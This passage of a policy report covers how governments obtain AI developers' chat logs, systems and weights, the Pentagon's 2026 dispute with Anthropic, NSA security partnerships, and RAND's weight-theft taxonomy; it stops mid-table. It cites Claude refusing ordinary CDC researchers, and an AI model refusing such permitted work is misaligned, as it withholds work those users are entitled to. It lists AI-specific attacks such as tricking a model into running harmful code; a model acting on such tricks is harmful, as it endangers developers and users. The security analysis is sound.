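Collection continued after the lapse because the court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and directives remain binding until it expires, on 17 March 2027 by one advocacy group's calculation. The court reportedly criticised the FBI's search tools in an opinion that the government has not published. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that the agencies needed a renewal soon so that companies would not refuse to comply (Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass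 Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). His worry has some basis, since Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) had reported in April that some phone carriers might stop taking part if the law expired. By early December Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

A warrant rule would do little for a chatbot's foreign users, because the proposals protect only Americans.

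### Chat logs, internal systems and weights

Chat logs are the easiest data to demand from an AI developer. A model has to receive a user's question in readable form to answer it, and developers usually keep the conversation for some time. They can therefore hand over readable copies, as Apple can with its ordinary backups. American police can obtain conversations with a search warrant, and an agency can obtain those of a foreign target abroad under FISA. Under an agreement in force since 2022, British authorities can send orders for content directly to American companies, as long as the orders do not target people in the United States.

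Technical capability notices would matter more if developers began to offer chats they could not read. A notice could then require a developer to keep the ability to read them, as one did with Apple's backups. An American prosecutor might also turn to the All Writs Act again to make a developer build a tool that recovers one suspect's deleted conversations.

Developers can limit what they hand over by keeping less data. When a grand jury demanded data about an account from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected. But a developer does not fully control what it keeps. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until late September.

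Internal systems are better protected, at least for American developers in the United States. Section 702 forbids the agencies from targeting Americans, including American companies. A French engineer at an American developer's Paris office could still be a target if analysts expected to find foreign intelligence in his messages. A foreign developer is much more exposed, because its staff are non-Americans outside the United States. The agencies could use a directive to obtain any of their email or documents held by an American provider, though they may not collect trade secrets to help American companies.

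None of these powers was designed to collect model weights, and no government is publicly known to have used one to do so. An American developer's weights are not the communications of a foreign target, so Section 702 does not plausibly reach them. The broader FISA power to demand "any tangible things" from a business might have reached them, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020. The law is less clear for a foreign developer that stores its weights with an American cloud company. A FISA court order can cover a customer's stored backups, and there is no obvious legal difference between a backup and a file of weights in a rented account.

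Britain's law is the broadest. It allows warrants to interfere with equipment to obtain communications or "any other information", and communications companies must help carry them out. That wording could cover model weights held in London, including Google DeepMind's, but a minister and a judicial commissioner would have to consider the seizure necessary and proportionate.

| Power | Chat logs | Internal systems | Weights |
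|---|---|---|---|
| American search warrant, with an All Writs Act order | Yes | Yes, for evidence of a crime | Conceivably, as evidence; the developer would know |
| British warrant, with a technical capability notice | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, on the wording; no known case |
| Section 702 | Yes, for foreign targets abroad | Foreign staff abroad, and foreign developers' accounts with American providers | Not an American developer's; untested for a foreign developer's in an American cloud |

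Powers over the model itself, which arose in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, are a separate matter.

### What developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests for user data. Content requests are for users' conversations, and non-content requests are for details such as names and payment records. Governments make emergency requests without a court order when someone's life may be at risk.

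| Developer and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives its latest figures. The number of requests the company received grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, probably because it gained users and investigators discovered that chat logs are useful. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both content requests it received and 7 of the 20 others. It does not explain why its numbers are small, but it tells agencies to approach the customer directly where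 possible, and many of its customers are businesses.

These counts describe ordinary police work. OpenAI's table leaves out FISA orders and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand limited details about a user without going to a judge. Anthropic reports such demands once a year, after a one-year delay, and its figure for 2023 was "0-99". American law lets companies publish only ranges, so a company that received no directives would report the same figure as one that received 99. Each directive can also cover many targets. The reports are therefore good evidence that governments want chat logs, but almost no evidence of how often intelligence agencies obtain them.

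### Why a secrecy order defeats detection

A company's security staff look for suspicious activity, such as an unfamiliar login, a large transfer at night or an engineer opening accounts without a reason. An order to hand over data produces none of these signs, because an authorised employee runs an approved search and sends the result through an approved channel, and the logs record legitimate work. Better defences make no difference, because the company itself is collecting the data.

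Employees who think a disclosure is improper could normally warn the affected users or their own colleagues, but a secrecy order forbids it. A FISA directive requires the company to keep the collection secret, and a national security letter usually bars it from telling the customer. Anthropic promises to notify users when a government requests their data, with exceptions that include legal bans. Users and their governments cannot object to an order they don't know about. A foreign ministry that used an American chatbot would have to assume that a directive was possible and could not check whether one existed.

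An agency can also send its directive to the company that hosts the developer's servers, and the developer's own lawyers may never see it. Congress made this easier in 2024 by broadening the definition of "electronic communication service provider", but it is not publicly known whether an agency has done this to an AI company.

Apple's customers learned something was wrong because Apple had to withdraw encryption that it had promised even Apple could not break. A developer that can already read its users' chats has no such feature to withdraw, so its users would not get the same warning.

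Attackers can also exploit systems built to give governments data. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who forged emergency requests from police officers. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers who broke into several phone companies had copied information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests. The secrecy around such systems also helps intruders, because few employees know what normal traffic looks like.

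## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer's home state can also pressure it openly, as its customer and regulator. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. Officials set a deadline, threatened to use a Korean War emergency law, and then declared the company a national security risk. This was not an attack, since nobody broke into Anthropic's systems, recruited its staff or secretly copied its files.

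### Two excluded uses

The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out largely undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

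Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because once it had delivered a finished model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

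In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had to allow "all lawful uses" before Claude could go onto GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

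### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. Lin later pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

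Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

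The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The administration never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Lawfare reported that it had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its powers were due to run until September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers that the government might have used:

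- Priority orders make a company fill the government's order before anyone else's. Agencies use them regularly, including for software. An AI developer would have to serve the government first, with the product it already sells.
- Compelled contracts and allocation go further. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War, but courts have hardly tested the power.

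How the Act could affect a model depends on what the government demands. The mildest demand would be for the existing Claude without the contractual limits. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, and Anthropic would argue that it sells no such product to anyone. The regulations let a company refuse a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad wording favours the government, though he also cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side has a "slam dunk".

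Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to justify, because the result looks much more like a new product. Federal agencies have claimed that the Act can force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could repeat Apple's free-speech argument from the iPhone case, but the government's position would be stronger than it was against Apple, because this Act lets it direct industry, unlike the All Writs Act it relied on then. Still, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* said either demand would be "without precedent".

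Delivery of the weights falls somewhere between the two. It would require no new training, so the government could argue that the weights already exist and that the president may allocate them. Anthropic could reply that it does not supply weights as a product, and the regulations by default let companies reject orders for "an item not supplied". That reply would be weaker if the military only wanted to run a copy, because Anthropic already delivers models for classified systems it cannot access. It would be stronger if officials wanted to study the weights or give them to a competitor. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a different part of the Act and required developers only to report on their weights.

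Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and go straight to court. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour, but it did not.

### A designation meant for hostile suppliers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress passed the older one, now section 3252 of Title 10, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers similar conduct by "any person". No American company had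 publicly received such a designation before, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*.

A designation under section 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a company's products out of sensitive military systems, including when a contractor supplies them. It does not let him exclude the company from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work. Hegseth's announcement therefore went well beyond the law. His formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

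The written justification was a four-page memo that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court the government gave up the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

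### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction. In her ruling, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), she called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

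| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Lin, 27 August: unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Pentagon's procedural failures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

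The courts could reach different conclusions about hostility without contradicting each other because the statutes are worded differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing more to the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 Act as also requiring malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

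The majority's evidence of unreliability was thin. It relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer some researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since worked with the government to fix the problem. The court also cited Anthropic's supposed objection to a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Judge Gregory Katsas made a better point at the May hearing when he said the model was "still unpredictable", as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every developer's models are unpredictable, so this does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

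There is evidence for both courts' views of the motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, because he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed. Lin's view is supported by his announcement, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and by the complaint about the press in the memo.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, who said the Pentagon had decided first and found reasons afterwards. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The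 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier that adds its own limits takes a "veto power" over operations. As an example, Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the requirement would be a serious defect in an emergency.

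On CNBC in November, Michael said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record describes only the two exclusions, so he may have meant the company's commercial terms.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. His technical reason for the limits was that a model's maker knows best where it fails, which is hard to dismiss in the case of autonomous weapons. He also gave a political reason, that AI surveillance can undermine democracy even where the law permits it. The government's objection is strongest against this second reason, because legislators normally weigh surveillance against liberty. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the rules, and he blames the dispute on its failure to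 do so.

The Pentagon could have ended the disagreement by buying from someone else, whichever side is right about the limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier. Anthropic's complaint of coercion is about everything the government did beyond choosing a supplier. In its first reply to Hegseth, Anthropic wrote that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

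### How other developers responded

Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

OpenAI says its contracts contain limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company's principles of July 2026 rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. These are close to the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop. If OpenAI's contracts are as strict as its principles, the Pentagon's objection to limits set by vendors does not explain why it treated the two companies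 differently. The wording of OpenAI's contracts may leave more to the government's judgment, but this cannot be confirmed without seeing them.

Some employees of the competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief in its support.

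### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon got AI without Anthropic's limits by turning to other suppliers. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the switch was nearly complete. In November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

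Anthropic did not give way, and the government kept using its models while fighting the lawsuits. The military reportedly relied on them in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding security flaws.

Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had asked it about the designation. It still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. By then the injunction had blocked the broadest measures, so the valuation does not show how much damage a full ban would have done.

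Covert means would have gained the Pentagon little. It and its contractors already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not monitor, so stealing the weights would only have given it another copy. The Pentagon lacked the company's permission, and for a retrained model it would also have wanted the help of the company's engineers. A government can seek both openly, because it can cancel contracts, threaten a company's other customers and restrict its products, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A friendly foreign government has much less such power over an American developer.

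Open pressure also gives the developer a chance to resist. Anthropic could publish its refusal and ask judges to block the measures against it, whereas a company that receives a secret surveillance directive can challenge it only in a secret court.

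## American intelligence agencies as protectors of AI developers

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other parts of the American government were offering to protect Anthropic and its competitors from foreign spies. Some of the agencies that would provide this protection, such as the NSA, also break into computer systems abroad. This experience makes them good defenders, but a developer that accepts their help also reveals its defences to agencies skilled at breaking in.

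### The NSA's two missions

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects American ones, chiefly on classified and military networks. The NSA's website (2026) lists cybersecurity and signals intelligence side by side. The two missions need similar skills, since someone who knows how to break into a router also knows how to secure one. Intercepted messages can also help defenders by revealing which companies a foreign service plans to attack.

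An agency's defence and spying missions conflict when Americans and foreigners rely on the same faulty product. Repairing the flaw protects the Americans but stops the agency from using it to read the foreigners' messages. A reputation for defence can also help an agency spy. RSA, for example, said it adopted Dual EC when it trusted the NSA to strengthen encryption.

In December 2013 the review group that President Obama had set up after Snowden's disclosures recommended moving the NSA's defensive staff into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive operations in 2016, though in 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate to give defence more prominence. Britain also combines offence and defence in one agency. Its National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies and would advise a developer in London, is part of GCHQ, the agency that broke into Belgacom.

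### Disclosing or keeping a software flaw

The American government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017. They cover newly discovered flaws in software and hardware that the public does not know about:

1. The agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
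2. The secretariat informs other agencies, among them the CIA, the FBI and the Commerce Department. Any of them can argue for telling the manufacturer or for keeping the flaw secret.
3. If the agencies disagree, a board of their representatives votes.
4. The government then either tells the manufacturer, if possible within seven business days, or keeps the flaw and reconsiders the decision every year.

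The board considers how widely Americans use the product, how likely another country is to find the flaw, and what intelligence the flaw could yield. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had passed through its internal review. That figure does not show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. Keeping even one flaw secret can do serious harm. According to press reports, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in British hospitals and many other places.

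These rules would not cover most of what the NSA might learn while helping an AI developer, because they apply to flaws in products and exclude mistakes in configuring them. An NSA adviser would mostly learn which employees have too much access, where the company keeps its weights and which alarms nobody monitors. How the agency could use that knowledge would depend on surveillance law and its agreement with the company.

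AI models are also getting better at finding security flaws. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The order contains no rule about flaws that an agency would rather keep secret and use for spying.

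The NSA has reasons to want such models for both its defensive and its foreign intelligence missions. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

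### What NSPM-11 offers and asks

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It gives the main security officials these tasks:

| Official | Tasks that affect developers |
|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Form security partnerships with developers; buy new models faster; give priority to intelligence on foreign AI |
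| Secretary of War | Form security partnerships; buy new models faster; revise the policy on autonomous weapons |
| NSA director | Form security partnerships through the agency's AI Security Center; help write testing methods and security standards |
| FBI director | None by name, although the memorandum is addressed to him |

The partnerships are for "willing" companies and may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, help with vetting staff, security research and better protection for data centres. The officials had 120 days, until early October, to develop the partnerships. No list of participating companies appears to be public.

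Threat intelligence is probably the most valuable help agencies can give, because a developer cannot produce it alone. Twitter reportedly learned about Ali Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials rather than from its own monitoring. Agencies also publish some warnings. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, explained how to recognise distillation, and suggested subtly altering the answers sent to suspected culprits. A classified warning could also identify a particular employee or break-in.

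Vetting is harder to provide on a large scale. A company can check references and criminal records, but not what the government knows about foreign intelligence officers and their contacts. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a standard government background check can take months or years, and by some counts nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Sella Nevo of RAND told the magazine that most work in AI labs does not require direct access to the full weights, so a developer could reserve the strictest checks for the few people who have it.

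The NSA can also offer lessons from its failure to stop Snowden. Anne Neuberger, who was its chief risk officer after his disclosures, told AI Frontiers that the agency began treating every employee as a possible risk. It required two authorised people to approve sensitive actions, watched for unusual behaviour and commissioned independent audits.

In return, the government wants access to their models. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". Defense One noted that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version on government computers or testing it on classified networks. Only running a version on government computers would normally give the agency a copy of the weights.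 The memorandum does not specifically ask developers for their weights.

It does restrict suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This clearly rules out a remote off switch, but it may not rule out a contract that excludes certain uses, the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Such a contract gives the supplier no technical control, but an agency could argue that enforcing the exclusion in court would prevent use.

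The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn these policies into contract requirements.

On surveillance, NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and requires agencies to respect Americans' privacy rights. This does not address Anthropic's objection that existing law permits too much surveillance. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum's classified annex could add stricter or looser rules.

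Foreign developers get none of this protection. The partnerships are meant to secure American technology, while the Director of National Intelligence must prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens American security, "economic security, and strategic competitiveness". The instruction contains no exception for allies, although it also calls for a strategy to share findings with them. The American rule against stealing trade secrets to help American companies still applies.

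### Tests before release

Government testing also gives agencies inside knowledge of the industry. Trump's order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order requires confidentiality, protection against insider threats and limits on how the government uses what it receives. It also forbids agencies from using the scheme to create a licensing system.

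The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they cannot decline the NSA's assessment of it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that developers "can't see or contest" the test.

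The Commerce Department had been doing this work more openly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its AI centre in August 2024, and other large companies have joined since. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, the centre had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre has since stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

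In Semafor's *View*, a columnist argues that the real purpose of early access is to give the government a head start, which could help both its cyberattacks and its defences. The order gives only defensive reasons. If the columnist is right, the NSA could use a test to learn how useful a model would be to its hackers, without any covert access to the developer.

Friendly governments can also get access to a model through testing, without having to break into its developer. In April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos through Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

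### Former intelligence officers on the payroll

Developers are also hiring people who used to work for these agencies:

- OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in June 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that it had also hired from the CIA.
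- Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director. As Constantin notes, the company has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counter-intelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. They may not all have been intelligence officers. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that such jobs mostly pay $200,000 to $500,000, and that companies value former officers who can recognise attempts to recruit or blackmail staff. OpenAI trains its employees for such approaches, and in one scenario described in Mint's *AI companies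 play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a spy takes a child to a playground to befriend an OpenAI employee.

All the people named in these reports had left government, so these are not cases of an agency placing a serving officer in a company. No published evidence shows that any of them has passed a developer's secrets to a former employer. Their old ties still create a possible conflict of interest. A security chief might hesitate to investigate former colleagues, or might be too willing to do them an informal favour. But someone who has worked for the NSA is better placed than most to recognise its methods, though secrecy rules limit what they can tell the rest of the security team.

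AI developers also send staff to intelligence agencies. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. It was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only set up the system. The arrangement gives the NSA access, with Anthropic's consent, to people who know the company's technology well.

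### The FBI's quantum team

The government has organised protection differently for quantum computing, which could one day break much of today's encryption. ExecutiveGov describes a counter-intelligence team, led by the FBI, that includes members from the CIA, the NSA and the departments of War and Homeland Security. Its experts in quantum technology, information security and insider threats look for an organisation's weak points, write a plan for its particular risks and connect it with help, so that researchers do not have to stop their work to improve security.

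Michael Massetti, the FBI section chief who leads the team, said it does not simply offer organisations a "menu of options". NSPM-11 more closely resembles such a menu because it lists kinds of help and leaves the agencies to arrange them. The FBI's role is clearer in quantum research than in AI, as a June order confirmed that it leads the work of protecting quantum research. In AI, the FBI investigates cases such as Alfozan's, while NSPM-11 assigns the partnerships to the intelligence, defence and energy departments.

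The FBI's leadership of the quantum team offers some reassurance to a company that worries about its protectors, because the bureau's main counter-intelligence job is to catch spies in the United States. But the worry remains, since the CIA and the NSA are also on the team. To write a good plan, the team has to know where an organisation is exposed, and that knowledge would be just as useful for breaking in. It is not clear from Massetti's published remarks whether the member agencies may use it for anything else.

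### Blind spots and dependence

No published evidence shows that an American agency has used protective work at an AI developer to gain covert access to it. The risk is an inference from what the agencies would know and what they can do. American law reduces the risk, but it protects a company less abroad, as the MUSCULAR taps showed.

An agency could also harm a developer unintentionally. If it keeps a record of many companies' weaknesses, a hostile service can steal the whole record at once. The Shadow Brokers and Snowden both obtained material that the NSA had strong reasons to guard.

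American agencies may also leave some threats out of their warnings. They have warned companies about friendly spies, as the CIA did over the French target list of 1993. But the NSA itself tapped Google's links. A developer that relied on the NSA for warnings would probably not hear about the NSA's own operations or its joint operations with GCHQ.

The same officials may later regulate the companies they protect. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants "candid and comprehensive" talks with developers and is considering mandatory incident reporting. A company that asks his agencies for help with a security failure might worry that it is also informing its future regulator.

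A bill from November would go further by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about how they trained the models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This information could include algorithmic secrets, depending on how much detail the NSA asked for.

A developer that depends on official warnings also has more to lose in a dispute with the government. When an agency cancels a company's contracts under NSPM-11, it can make exceptions for up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted reasons. The drafters evidently saw that a contract dispute could cut off warnings. But agencies don't have to make the exception, and the memorandum gives companies no right to demand help.

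## How RAND and the developers describe state attackers

Developers and their advisers often describe state attackers in terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report, which covers only the theft of model weights, lists ways to steal them, estimates which attackers could use each one, and recommends protections suited to those attackers. It draws on published attacks and interviews with 32 experts, including six national security officials and fourteen senior staff of frontier developers.

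### The 38 attack vectors

RAND calls each method that brings an attacker closer to the weights an attack vector, and it sorts 38 vectors into nine categories. Four categories, with 15 vectors, concern digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five categories contain 23 vectors:

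- AI-specific attacks (five), such as distillation, or tricking a model into running harmful code.
- Access to hard-to-reach data or networks (three), such as wiretaps.
- Physical access (seven), from planted USB sticks to a military takeover.
- Supply chain attacks (three), such as tampering with equipment that the developer buys.
- Human intelligence (five), such as bribery and extortion.

RAND included an attack vector if it found a real attack that used it or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely. It included a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them, though nothing about those attacks was public. It warns that one neglected vector is usually enough for an attacker, and that heavy spending on network security does not make up for weak protection against spies among the staff.

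### Five tiers of attacker

RAND's tiers, called operational capacity categories, describe the resources behind one operation:

| Tier | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
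| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
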